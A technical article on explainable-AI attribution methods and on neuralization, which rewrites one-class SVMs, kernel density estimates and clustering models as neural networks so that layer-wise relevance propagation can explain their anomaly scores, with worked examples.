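# Neuralization and the extension of attribution methods from classifiers to clustering, anomaly detection and regression

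## How attribution explains a classifier (to 2017)

Neuralization is a technique in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that studies why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Without retraining, it rewrites a trained model that is not a neural network, such as a clustering model or an anomaly detector, as a neural network that computes the same score or makes the same decision. The rewriting is useful because some of the fastest explanation methods pass a network's output back through its layers, and many models in everyday use have no layers. Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin and neighbouring institutes developed the technique from 2018 onwards, building on methods that they and others had created for neural network classifiers.

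### Attribution on a linear classifier

A classifier assigns each input to a class. An input is a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, called features, such as sensor readings or pixel brightness. The classifier computes a score $f(x)$ from these features, and the sign of the score determines the class. An attribution method explains one such score by giving each feature a number $R_i$, called its relevance, for its contribution to $f(x)$. A negative relevance marks evidence against the class. For images, the relevances form a heatmap over the pixels.

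The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant, the bias:

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

One could take $w_i x_i$ as the contribution of feature $i$. That leaves the bias unassigned, and it tacitly compares the input with an all-zero input, which may mean nothing in the application. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, instead start from a root point $\tilde{x}$, an input for which $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$. Subtracting $f(\tilde{x})$ from $f(x)$ changes nothing, since it is zero, but the bias cancels and the score becomes a plain sum over features. Each term of the sum is the relevance of one feature:

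$$R_i = w_i \, (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

A feature therefore scores highly if it differs from its value at the root point and if the model is sensitive to it. The root point serves as the reference point of the explanation, the input against which it measures change. For a classifier the roots lie on the decision boundary, and Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, chose them because the model is maximally uncertain there. (A regression model, which predicts a quantity such as a price, has no such natural zero.)

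Suppose a classifier flags faulty machines from vibration $x_1$ and temperature $x_2$, in standardised units, with $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 - 4$. A machine at $(3, 2)$ scores 4 and is flagged as faulty. The nearest root is $(1.4, 1.2)$, which gives vibration a relevance of 3.2 and temperature 0.8. The root $(1, 2)$, a machine at the same temperature but with less vibration, gives relevances of 4 and 0, and the root $(2, 0)$ gives 2 and 2. Each attribution is correct for its own reference point, so an attribution is incomplete unless that point is stated.

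In each case the relevances add up to 4, the score itself. This property is called conservation, and most of the methods below are designed to satisfy it. Conservation alone does not make a heatmap informative. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out that one could spread any positive score evenly over all pixels, or assign all of it to the first pixel, and either heatmap would conserve the output without explaining anything about the picture.

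### Removal, gradients and propagation

Most useful classifiers are nonlinear, so a single set of weights no longer describes them. The main attribution methods then give different results, even for a function as simple as $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with non-negative inputs, which Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) used as a test case in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. At the input $(3, 2)$ the function's value is 3, and each method has to divide that 3 between the two features.

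Removal methods delete features, usually by setting them to zero or to their values at a reference point, and record the change in the output. Occlusion deletes one feature at a time. For the maximum it assigns $3 - 2 = 1$ to the first feature and $3 - 3 = 0$ to the second, so two thirds of the output stay unexplained: when one feature goes, the other covers for most or all of it. The Shapley value avoids this. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among cooperating players, and it averages the effect of adding feature $i$ to every subset $S$ of the other features:

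$$R_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of features, and $x_S$ is the input with only the features in $S$ kept. With two features, both subsets have weight one half. The first feature gets $\tfrac12(3-0) + \tfrac12(3-2) = 2$ and the second gets $\tfrac12(2-0) + \tfrac12(3-3) = 1$. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) recount in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that this is the only assignment that satisfies four axioms together: it conserves the output, treats interchangeable features alike, is linear in the model, and gives nothing to a feature that has no effect. It also works for any function, because it needs only outputs. However, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit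 at 15 or 20 features, beyond which users must use random samples of subsets or shortcuts for particular models.

Gradient methods replace deletion with calculus. Sensitivity analysis scores each feature by the squared slope $(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$ at the input. These scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, so they describe how the output would vary and leave its actual value unexplained; for a car detector, they show what would make an image more or less of a car. Gradient × Input multiplies the slope by the feature, $R_i = x_i \, \partial f/\partial x_i$, and so brings the value of the feature back in. Integrated Gradients goes further and averages the slope along the straight line from a reference point to the input:

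$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\tilde{x} + t\,(x-\tilde{x})\big)\,dt$$

The Integrated Gradients scores sum to $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$, and hence to $f(x)$ if the reference point is a root. The number of gradient evaluations depends on how finely one divides the line, but this takes far less computation than evaluating a million subsets. However, the line covers only a small part of the input space. At $(3, 2)$ and all along the line from the origin, the slope of the maximum is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, so Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients both return 3 and 0. At $(2, 3)$ they return 0 and 3. Deep networks have many more such jumps. Samek and colleagues fed consecutive frames of a weightlifting video to an image classifier and found that the gradient changed much faster than the prediction did.

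Propagation methods use the network's own structure. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced, starts with the output score and hands it down layer by layer until it reaches the input. If $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ in one layer, neuron $j$ in the layer below receives

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

where $z_{jk}$ measures how much $j$ contributed to activating $k$. The fractions for each $k$ sum to one, so no relevance appears or disappears on the way, much as current entering a junction in a circuit must leave it. Conservation therefore holds along the whole chain:

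$$\sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k = \dots = f(x)$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) conserves relevance from layer to layer, except for the share that biases can absorb. It needs only one forward pass and one backward pass. In a comparison by Samek and colleagues on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, LRP produced 204 explanations per second, Integrated Gradients 5.8 and occlusion 2.4.

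### LRP by hand

The maximum of two non-negative numbers is also the output of a small network. Its hidden layer has three neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$$

The output neuron computes $0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2 + 0.5h_3$. At $(3, 2)$ the hidden activations are 1, 0 and 5, and the output is $0.5 + 0 + 2.5 = 3$.

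The backward pass starts with a relevance of 3 at the output. The three hidden neurons contributed 0.5, 0 and 2.5, so they receive those amounts. At the next layer, what counts as a contribution depends on the rule chosen, and the basic rule, LRP-0, uses activation times weight. For $h_1$ the contributions are $+3$ and $-2$, which sum to 1, so its relevance of 0.5 splits into $+1.5$ for $x_1$ and $-1$ for $x_2$. For $h_3$ the contributions are 3 and 2, so its relevance of 2.5 splits into 1.5 and 1. The total relevance is therefore 3 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

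A second rule counts only positive weights, so $x_2$, which inhibits $h_1$, gets none of that neuron's relevance and $x_1$ gets all 0.5. The split at $h_3$ stays the same, and the totals are now 2 and 1.

| Method at the input (3, 2) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient × Input | 3 | 0 | 3 |
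| Integrated Gradients from the origin | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| LRP, basic rule | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| LRP, positive weights only | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The basic rule agrees with Gradient × Input not only in the table but in every network of this type without biases, as Samek and colleagues prove, so it inherits the gradient's noise. The positive-weight rule's match with the Shapley value is specific to this function, but the rule has the more general advantage of being continuous. When the input moves from $(2.01, 2)$ to $(2, 2.01)$, Gradient × Input shifts its entire score from one feature to the other, while the positive-weight rule's scores change from 1.01 and 1.00 to 1.00 and 1.01.

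### Deep Taylor decomposition at one neuron

The example gives no reason to prefer one sharing rule to another. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by constraints that many rules satisfy, and the early choices among these rules were largely heuristic. Montavon and colleagues proposed deep Taylor decomposition (DTD), which derives the rules from reference points.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by a linear one, so the formula $w_i(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$ can be applied. Expanding a whole deep network at once works badly. A root close to the input is hard to find, and it may be an adversarial example, which looks unchanged to a person even though the network's output has dropped sharply. Some functions are also unsuited to linear approximation. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* gives the example $f(x, y) = x \cdot y$,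 whose two features matter only jointly near the origin. DTD therefore makes a separate expansion at each neuron, where the function is simple.

Take a neuron $k$ with inputs $a_j \ge 0$ from the layer below, weights $w_{jk}$ and a bias $b_k \le 0$. Suppose its relevance is its activation times a positive constant:

$$R_k = c_k \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

While the neuron is active this function is linear. An expansion at a root $\tilde{a}$ is then exact, and the share that flows to input $j$ is $c_k w_{jk}(a_j - \tilde{a}_j)$. Everything now depends on the root. Activations cannot be negative, so the root should have no negative entries either. One way to find such a root is to start at $a$ and shrink only the inputs with positive weights, all by the same fraction $t$. By the time they reach zero, nothing but inhibiting inputs and a non-positive bias remains, so the neuron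 must have switched off somewhere on the way. That point is the root. Inserting it gives inputs with positive weights the share $t\,c_k a_j w_{jk}$ and all others zero. Since the shares must add up to $R_k$, the unknown fraction drops out:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k\;\frac{w_{jk}^+\, a_j}{\sum_i w_{ik}^+\, a_i}$$

Here $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. This is the positive-weight rule from the example, called the $z^+$-rule in the literature. For the neuron $h_1$, the root is $(2, 2)$, the point where $x_1$ has decreased until it equals $x_2$. The basic rule corresponds to a root at the origin, which is much farther from the data. This distance helps explain why its results are noisier.

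If the inputs can take any real value, the nearest root lies straight back along the weight vector, and the same calculation yields the $w^2$-rule:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{w_{ik}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'k}^2}\, R_k$$

The earlier machine example used this rule to split the score of 4 into 3.2 and 0.8, in proportion to its squared weights, which are 4 and 1.

Montavon and colleagues tested DTD on a network with 400 hidden neurons that had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Sensitivity analysis assigned considerable relevance to the image border, which contains no information. A single Taylor expansion at a nearby root left a large part of the output unattributed. The DTD rules conserved the output and produced no negative relevance, but their heatmaps were blurred. This network suited the theory because it had one hidden layer and training kept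 all biases at zero or below. In deeper networks, the factor $c_k$ is only approximately constant. The approximation is plausible because $c_k$ depends on any one activation only through two nested sums and so should vary little, but this argument does not bound the error.

### Soft minimum and soft maximum

Networks often contain pooling layers, which have no learned weights and reduce many values to one, for instance their maximum. The original LRP paper sent all relevance to the winning input. The explanation then jumps whenever two inputs swap places. Smooth versions of the two operations remove the jump. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, write them as

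$$\text{smax}^\gamma\{a_i\} = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_i e^{\gamma a_i}, \qquad \text{smin}^\gamma\{a_i\} = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_i e^{-\gamma a_i}$$

The parameter $\gamma > 0$ is the stiffness. The soft minimum of 1 and 3 is 0.87 when $\gamma = 1$ and 0.99999 when $\gamma = 5$. For $n$ values, the soft minimum is at most $\log(n)/\gamma$ below the true minimum. Some versions use the mean of the exponentials instead of their sum, which raises the result by $\log(n)/\gamma$.

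To send relevance back through a soft minimum, one can give input $i$, with value $a_i$, the fraction $e^{-\beta a_i}/\sum_{i'} e^{-\beta a_{i'}}$, where $\beta$ is a stiffness used in the backward pass. For two inputs with values 1 and 3, setting $\beta = 1$ gives the first 88 per cent of the relevance and the second 12 per cent. A larger $\beta$ brings the rule closer to winner-takes-all, and a smaller one spreads the relevance more evenly.

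### Testing an explanation by pixel-flipping

Researchers cannot check an explanation of a network's output against a correct one, because that would require knowing how the network decides. They usually use pixel-flipping instead, which removes all the features one at a time, from most to least relevant, and records the output after each removal. A steep early drop, which makes the area under the output curve small, suggests that the explanation found features the model depends on. In the machine example, where removing a feature means setting it to zero, removing vibration first lowers the score from 4 to −2 and flips the decision, while removing temperature first lowers it only to 2. An explanation that ranks vibration first therefore does better on this test. The test cannot distinguish relevances of 3.2 and 0.8 from relevances of 4 and 0, because it uses only their order.

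The result also depends on how one removes a feature. A black square makes a photograph unusual, which may itself lower the output. Montavon and colleagues recommend removals that keep the input as close as possible to realistic data, and later experiments fill the gap with plausible values. Even so, a steep curve can mislead. When Samek and colleagues ran the test on two image classifiers, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and LRP all did much better than a random order. Integrated Gradients had by far the fastest initial drop, but its curve then levelled off. With a tenth of its pixels removed, a picture of a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog had lost most of its score but still looked almost intact. Removing the pixels to which the network was most sensitive had in effect created an adversarial example.

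Using pixel-flipping to select a method's settings, as Montavon and colleagues advise for LRP in their 2017 tutorial, gives that method an advantage in later comparisons that use the same test. Pixel-flipping also does not measure whether a person can understand the heatmap.

### Models without labels or layers

Classifiers learn from examples with labels, which record the right class. Much data has none. Clustering sorts such data into groups of similar points; the popular k-means method represents each group by its centre and assigns a new point to the nearest one. Anomaly detection looks for points that do not fit the rest, such as a scratched part among sound ones. Density estimation measures how common data are in each region of the input space. A kernel density estimate does so by placing a bump on every training point $u_k$ and averaging the heights:

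$$p(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^N e^{-\gamma \|x - u_k\|^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training points and $\gamma$ sets how narrow the bumps are. A low density can then mark an anomaly.

People often use unsupervised models to understand their data, so explanations would be at least as useful for these models as for classifiers. But Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) observe in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* that research on explanation had concentrated on supervised learning, which uses labels, and on deep classifiers in particular. Part of the reason is technical. Without labels, there is no given boundary between classes to supply a root point. K-means and density estimates are also built from distances to stored points, so they have no sequence of layers for LRP to follow.

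The raw scores are also hard to attribute. With two training points at 0 and 4 on a line and $\gamma = 1$, the density and its slope are both zero to fourteen decimal places at $x = 10$, an obvious outlier, and again at $x = 20$. The score is flat where the anomaly is greatest, so a gradient method has almost nothing to distribute.

Near the training points, a different difficulty arises, and it affects classifiers built from the same bumps. Suppose one class has a training point at $(0, 0)$ and the other at $(4, 0)$, and the score is the first bump minus the second. The decision boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 2$, so only the first feature matters for the class. At the input $(0.1, 0.5)$, however, the gradient is about $(-0.15, -0.77)$. It points back to the peak at the nearby training point and is five times as large for the irrelevant feature as for the relevant one. Bley and colleagues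 describe the same pattern in support vector machines with Gaussian kernels, whose scores form local peaks and troughs near the training data.

Removal methods still apply, with their usual drawbacks. One could also train a neural network to imitate the model and then explain the network, but the network may compute the same outputs from different features.

Neuralization-propagation (NEON) avoids the copy. It first rewrites the trained model algebraically as a network with a detection layer followed by pooling layers. Each neuron in the detection layer measures a direction in the input or a distance to it, and the pooling layers take hard or soft minima and maxima. NEON then uses LRP to pass the network's output back to the input features. Researchers applied this method to the one-class support vector machine, an anomaly detector, in 2018, and Kauffmann and colleagues applied it to k-means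 a year later.

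## Outliers of a one-class support vector machine (2018–2020)

The one-class support vector machine learns from normal examples alone and gives low scores to inputs unlike them. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2018) rewrote the model as a two-layer network and traced its anomaly scores back to the input features. The journal version appeared in *Pattern Recognition* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2020).

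An earlier attempt had worked only for some models. Schwenk and Bach (2014), in *Detecting Behavioral and Structural Anomalies in MediaCloud Applications*, monitored a video-conferencing service that ran as a graph of up to 160 connected software components. They counted the local patterns in each graph, where a pattern is one component with its direct neighbours, and trained one-class models on the counts. To find the faulty component they had to split the score among the patterns. They therefore used only kernels (functions that measure the similarity of two inputs) that are sums over features:

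$$k(x, x') = \sum_i k(x_i, x'_i)$$

A score built from such kernels is already a sum over features. On altered recordings of real video calls, one of these models detected every altered graph without a false alarm. It located the alterations less precisely, because each pattern covers several components and passes its score to all of them.

The Gaussian kernel, a common choice for one-class models, does not split in this way because it is a product over features. But its logarithm is a sum over features, and the 2018 method uses this.

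### The model

Training looks for a boundary that separates the data from the origin of a feature space, as far from the origin as possible:

$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\; \frac12\|w\|^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w, \Phi(x_i)\rangle \ge \rho - \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

Here $\Phi$ maps the $n$ training points into that space, $w$ and $\rho$ fix the boundary, and $\xi_i$ is the amount by which point $i$ falls short of it. The parameter $\nu$ controls the fraction of training points that the model treats as outliers. The trained model keeps only some of the training points, the support vectors $u_1, \dots, u_m$, each with a positive weight $\alpha_j$. The weights sum to one. With a Gaussian kernel, a new input receives the score

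$$g(x) = \sum_{j=1}^m \alpha_j \exp\Big(-\frac{\|x-u_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the width of the bumps. This is a weighted kernel density estimate with fewer bumps, and it is flat far from the data for the same reason. (A support vector machine with two classes also subtracts bumps, and Bley and colleagues later derived a different network for it.)

### Inlierness and outlierness

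The score $g$ ranks inputs from most to least typical, but it does not measure how anomalous an input is. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore define two separate quantities. A measure of inlierness $i(x)$ lies between zero and some upper bound, and it tends to zero as $x$ moves away to infinity. A measure of outlierness $o(x)$ is never negative and keeps growing with distance, so that for some power $q \ge 1$ and some constant $c > 0$

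$$\frac{o(tx)}{\|tx\|^q} \to c \quad\text{as } t \to \infty$$

The score $g$ already satisfies the first definition. For the second, they take $o(x) = -\log g(x)$, which is at least 0 because $g$ is at most 1, and which grows like $\|x\|^2/2\sigma^2$ far from the data. The logarithm also removes the flat tail. In the earlier example with training points at 0 and 4, the negative logarithm of the density is 36.7 at $x = 10$ and 256.7 at $x = 20$, with slopes of 12 and 32.

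The constant $c$ must be the same in every direction. This rules out the familiar negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian distribution with a covariance estimated from the data, which gives less weight to steps along directions of high variance. Kauffmann and colleagues object that the learned covariance overrides the natural metric of the input space. Their modelling choice has a drawback when two measurements normally rise and fall together. An analyst may want a reading that breaks this pattern to count for more than one that extends it, but the definition excludes measures that make this distinction at large distances. The natural metric also depends on units, since a length in millimetres contributes a million times as much to a squared distance as the same length in metres.

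### Any template or no template

The two quantities also require different networks. Suppose an aeroplane detector stores templates. An image shows an aeroplane if any template matches, so the detector can measure the image's similarity to each template and take the maximum. Ordinary image classifiers alternate detection and max-pooling in the same way.

An image is an outlier if it matches none of the aeroplane templates. An outlier detector therefore takes the minimum of the distances from the image to each template, and the image is an outlier if this minimum is large. This is easier than using a maximum, which would need a template for every possible image without an aeroplane, and the number of those grows exponentially with the size of the image.

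For the Gaussian kernel this network follows in two lines. One moves each weight into the exponent,

$$g(x) = \sum_j e^{-h_j}, \qquad h_j = \frac{\|x-u_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log \alpha_j$$

and takes the negative logarithm:

$$o(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{-h_j}$$

The first line is the detection layer. Its neurons compute effective distances, which increase as the support vector's weight decreases. The second line is a soft minimum with stiffness 1. No step involves an approximation.

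The t-Student kernel, $k = 1/(a + \|x-u_j\|^q)$ with $a > 0$, falls off more slowly with distance. The suitable measure for this kernel is $o(x) = m/g(x)$. The effective distances are $h_j = (a + \|x-u_j\|^q)/\alpha_j$, and the pooling layer takes their harmonic mean, $o = m/\sum_j h_j^{-1}$, which also acts as a soft minimum.

### Two steps back to the features

The backward pass first divides the outlierness among the support vectors. Deep Taylor decomposition needs a root point for the pooling layer, a set of effective distances whose soft minimum is zero. Subtracting $o$ from every $h_j$ gives one, because lowering all the inputs of a soft minimum by the same amount lowers its output by that amount. The slopes stay constant along this path, so the expansion is exact, and support vector $j$ receives

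$$R_j = p_j\, o(x), \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{-h_j}}{\sum_{j'} e^{-h_{j'}}}$$

The nearest support vectors receive most of the relevance, and the shares change smoothly as the input moves.

The second step divides each $R_j$ among the features. Kauffmann and colleagues treat the share $p_j$ and the gap between $o$ and $h_j$ as constants, so that $R_j$ depends on the input only through one squared distance:

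$$R_j = C_j \|x-u_j\|^2 + D_j$$

They then apply Integrated Gradients along the straight line between $u_j$ and $x$. If $D_j$ is negative, this line contains a point where $R_j$ is zero, and the integration starts there. If $D_j$ is positive, there is no such root, and the integration starts at the support vector itself, where $R_j$ still equals $D_j$. The relevance of feature $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i - u_{ij})^2}{\|x-u_j\|^2}\,\big(R_j - \max(0, D_j)\big)$$

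where $u_{ij}$ is the value of feature $i$ at support vector $j$. A squared distance is a sum of squared differences, and each feature receives its proportion of that sum.

For example, a model might have two support vectors, $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, each with weight $\tfrac12$, and $\sigma = 1$. The input $(1,3)$ then has squared distances of 10 and 18 to them, and its outlierness is 5.67.

| Support vector | $h_j$ | $p_j$ | $R_j$ | Unassigned | To $x_1$ | To $x_2$ |
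|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5.69 | 0.982 | 5.57 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 4.42 |
| (4, 0) | 9.69 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 1 | 5.67 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 4.47 |

Most of the outlierness goes to $x_2$, where the input differs from both support vectors by 3. The unassigned 0.66 comes from the term $-\log\tfrac12 = 0.69$ in the effective distance. Each support vector has half of the total weight, so even an input at the support vector $(0,0)$ has an outlierness of 0.69. This amount does not come from a difference between the input and the support vector, so no feature can receive it.

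The remainder can be much larger. If an input is close to only one of 1,000 equally weighted support vectors, about $\log 1000 = 6.9$ remains unassigned. Conservation therefore holds exactly in the first step but not always in the second.

At the input $(2,3)$, midway between the two support vectors, the outlierness is 6.5. The attribution gives 2 to $x_1$ and 4.5 to $x_2$, which add up to the outlierness. Sensitivity analysis would give $x_1$ a score of zero here, even though $x_1$ differs by 2 from both support vectors, because a step to the left moves the input closer to one support vector and equally far away from the other.

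The second step is also only approximate at this input, because it assumes that each support vector's share is constant. Each share is one half at $(2,3)$ but rises to almost 1 as the input moves towards that support vector. At $(1,3)$ the assumption is harmless for the dominant support vector, whose share only rises from 0.982 to nearly 1. Kauffmann and colleagues justify the assumption for cases in which one support vector dominates or all the effective distances change together, but they do not bound the error in other cases.

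### Why inliers need a different explanation

For inlierness, the detection layer computes $s_j = \alpha_j k(\|x-u_j\|)$ and the pooling layer sums these similarities, which is a soft version of taking their maximum. The only root is the point where all of them are zero, so the relevance of support vector $j$ is $s_j$, and the explanation identifies training examples similar to the input. In the example, an input at $(0.5, 0)$ has an inlierness of 0.442, of which the support vector at the origin contributes 0.441.

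For a typical input, going on from the support vectors to the features would add little. The most typical input lies on a support vector, at the top of a round bump that falls off equally in every direction, so no feature stands out. Features are more informative than support vectors for a distant outlier, because a user wants to know the direction in which it deviates. Two support vectors look much alike from far away, and it hardly matters which is nearer.

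### Tests with known causes and without

Kauffmann and colleagues built a test in which they knew the cause of each anomaly. They trained a Gaussian one-class model on images made of two 28 × 28 panels side by side, with a handwritten digit of one class on the left and nothing on the right. They then tested three kinds of image: normal ones, ones with an extra digit on the right, and ones that also had the wrong digit on the left. A correct explanation should assign relevance to neither panel in the first case, only the right panel in the second, and both panels in the third.

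The comparison model was a Gaussian distribution with a separate variance for each pixel, whose log-likelihood also splits into one term per pixel. Both methods did well on the first two kinds but assigned a little relevance to normal images. When both panels were wrong, the one-class model highlighted both, while the Gaussian assigned little relevance to the left one. The right panel had been blank throughout training, so its pixels had almost no variance, and dividing by the variance made any ink there outweigh everything else. Whether this is an error depends on how outlierness is defined. The test is based on the assumption that equal changes should count equally, but ink in a place that has always been blank is arguably more surprising than a badly matching digit.

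A second experiment used natural images, which have no known correct explanation. A single distance over a whole image is not very informative, because in many dimensions all images are far apart. The model therefore scored patches of 7 × 7 pixels in three colours and added up their outlierness. Kauffmann and colleagues trained it on 30,000 of the 31 million patches in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and evaluated the heatmaps with a modified form of pixel-flipping.

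The modification was necessary because blackening a pixel can make a photograph more anomalous. The modified procedure sets the difference between the input and every support vector to zero, one feature at a time. The outlierness must then fall, and when no differences remain, the input counts as an inlier. In the two-dimensional example, removing $x_2$ first lowers the outlierness from 5.67 to 1.17, while removing $x_1$ first lowers it only to 4.5.

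The method beat all the alternatives for every kernel in the main comparison: sensitivity analysis, the squared differences to the nearest and to the average support vector, an edge filter and a random order. The test favours the method, though. With a single support vector and a Gaussian kernel, removing a feature lowers the score by exactly the squared difference the method uses to rank it, so no order could do better. The half-flipped states also correspond to no real image, since one image cannot match several support vectors at once. The result supports the claim that the heatmaps reflect the model, but it is little evidence that they show what is wrong with a photograph. The nearest-support-vector baseline came close for exponential kernels, which include the Gaussian, so the soft sharing mainly adds continuity with these kernels.

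Kauffmann and colleagues got their most readable heatmaps by training the model on patches of the single image they wanted to explain, so that it picked out whatever was unusual within that image. In a photograph of a grid, they hid a circle too faint to see. The heatmap showed the circle, while an edge filter marked the whole grid. In another image, the method found a small defect but highlighted several lamps as well. It was also sensitive to artefacts from resizing. They presented only a few such images and did not measure accuracy.

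### Words as features

The last experiment used messages that up to ten people had labelled as neutral or as personal attacks. Each message was reduced to a list of the word stems it contained, and the one-class model learned from the neutral ones. In a sarcastic message that called someone an idiot, the stem "fantast" received the most relevance, followed by "idiot". The word "fantastic" is rare in neutral messages, so Kauffmann and colleagues warn against concluding that the model had detected the irony.

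Words missing from a message also received relevance, above all "the", "to" and "and", because the rule uses squared differences between the message and the support vectors. With features that are either 0 or 1, a squared difference is 1 if a word occurs in only one of the two messages and 0 otherwise. A word therefore scores highly if most of the nearby support vectors differ from the message on that word, whether the message contains it or lacks it. These missing words are a distraction for someone looking for abuse. The paper shows two messages and does not measure how often the highlighted words are the offensive ones.

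A month after the preprint, *Unsupervised Detection and Explanation of Latent-class Contextual Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Montavon and colleagues, 2018) applied the same rule to data from oil exploration. The model uses neighbouring measurements to help sort each measurement into a hidden class, such as sand or shale, and fits one sphere per class. It can then flag a measurement that is common overall but unusual for its surroundings. The explanation uses only the support vectors of the assigned class, so the same measurement gets a different explanation in sand than in shale. The detector outperformed its competitors on artificial data with known anomalies. The real reservoir data had no ground truth, so a domain expert judged the results.

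### Kernel density estimation

A kernel density estimate has the same form as the one-class score, except that every training point keeps its bump and all the weights are equal. Its outlierness was already a soft minimum over distances in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020). Montavon, Kauffmann, Samek and Müller worked out the explanation in a chapter of *xxAI* (2022), edited by Holzinger, Goebel and colleagues. They define

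$$o(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N e^{-\gamma\|x-u_k\|^2}\Big)$$

The detection layer computes the squared distances, and the pooling layer takes a soft minimum that uses the mean of the exponentials.

The backward pass differs only in that it distributes the whole score to the features. For the two points and the input of the worked example, with $\gamma = \tfrac12$ in both the forward and the backward pass, the outlierness is 11.35, twice the earlier value because of the factor $1/\gamma$. The features receive 1.22 and 10.13, which add up to the full score. This restores conservation, but it also spreads over the features the amount that had no source in them. A small constant in the denominator causes some relevance to be lost only when the input nearly coincides with a training point.

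The chapter also revises the earlier conclusion about inliers. A Gaussian bump is a product over features, and changing any one of them enough brings it to zero, so every feature has an equal claim on the score. To get a less uniform answer, Montavon and his co-authors replace the bumps with a large number $H$ of randomly drawn waves:

$$i(x) \approx \frac1H\sum_{j=1}^H \sqrt2\,\mu_j\cos(\omega_j^\top x + b_j)$$

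Here $\omega_j$ is a random direction, $b_j$ a random shift, and $\mu_j$ the average of the same wave over the training data. Unlike a bump, a wave has a direction, so its contribution can be divided among the features in proportion to the squares $\omega_{ij}^2$. The explanation now depends on the random draw of directions and shifts, so the chapter averages it over 100 repetitions.

Its main example is the yearly spending of 440 wholesale customers in six categories. The model uses the logarithm of each amount, rescaled to unit variance, and leaves out the customer under examination. Customer 339 spent 3 units on fresh goods, against an average of 12,000, and 15,601 on frozen goods, against an average of 3,072. The explanation attributes the customer's outlierness almost entirely to fresh goods, milk, frozen goods and detergents, though it attributes less to fresh goods than one would expect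 from such an extreme value.

This happens because the soft minimum compares the customer mainly with the most similar others, who belong to a group that buys little fresh food, 616 units on average. Spending on frozen goods sets customer 339 apart from that group. A comparison with overall averages would have ranked the categories differently, so a user has to know that the reference points are neighbours. A nearest-neighbour detector is the extreme case, because it uses a hard minimum, and its failures are discussed later.

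The chapter also applies the method to images. The image classifier VGG-16 turns each region of a photograph of scratched wood into a list of activations, and a density model is applied to these lists. Relevance then passes back through the density model and VGG-16 to the pixels. The scratch contributes to outlierness and the regular grain to inlierness. Only active neurons can pass relevance to the pixels, so the rule drops part of the score and the heatmap explains only the rest. One photograph is weak evidence, but it shows that the method does not depend on raw pixel distances.

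### Detectors that produce their own heatmaps

A different approach is to build a new detector whose output is already an explanation. In Fully Convolutional Data Description (FCDD), which Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, a convolutional network turns an image into a coarse grid. Each cell depends only on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. If $\phi$ is the network's output for a cell, the cell's anomaly value is $\sqrt{\phi^2+1}-1$. The sum over cells is the anomaly score, and the grid itself is the heatmap, which a fixed Gaussian blur enlarges to full resolution. With $a$ as the average cell value and $y = 1$ for anomalous images, each training image adds

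$$(1-y)\,a - y\log(1 - e^{-a})$$

to the loss. The first term pushes the cells of normal images towards zero, and the second penalises anomalous images whose cells stay there. The anomalous training images may be unrelated photographs, or normal ones with synthetic coloured blobs.

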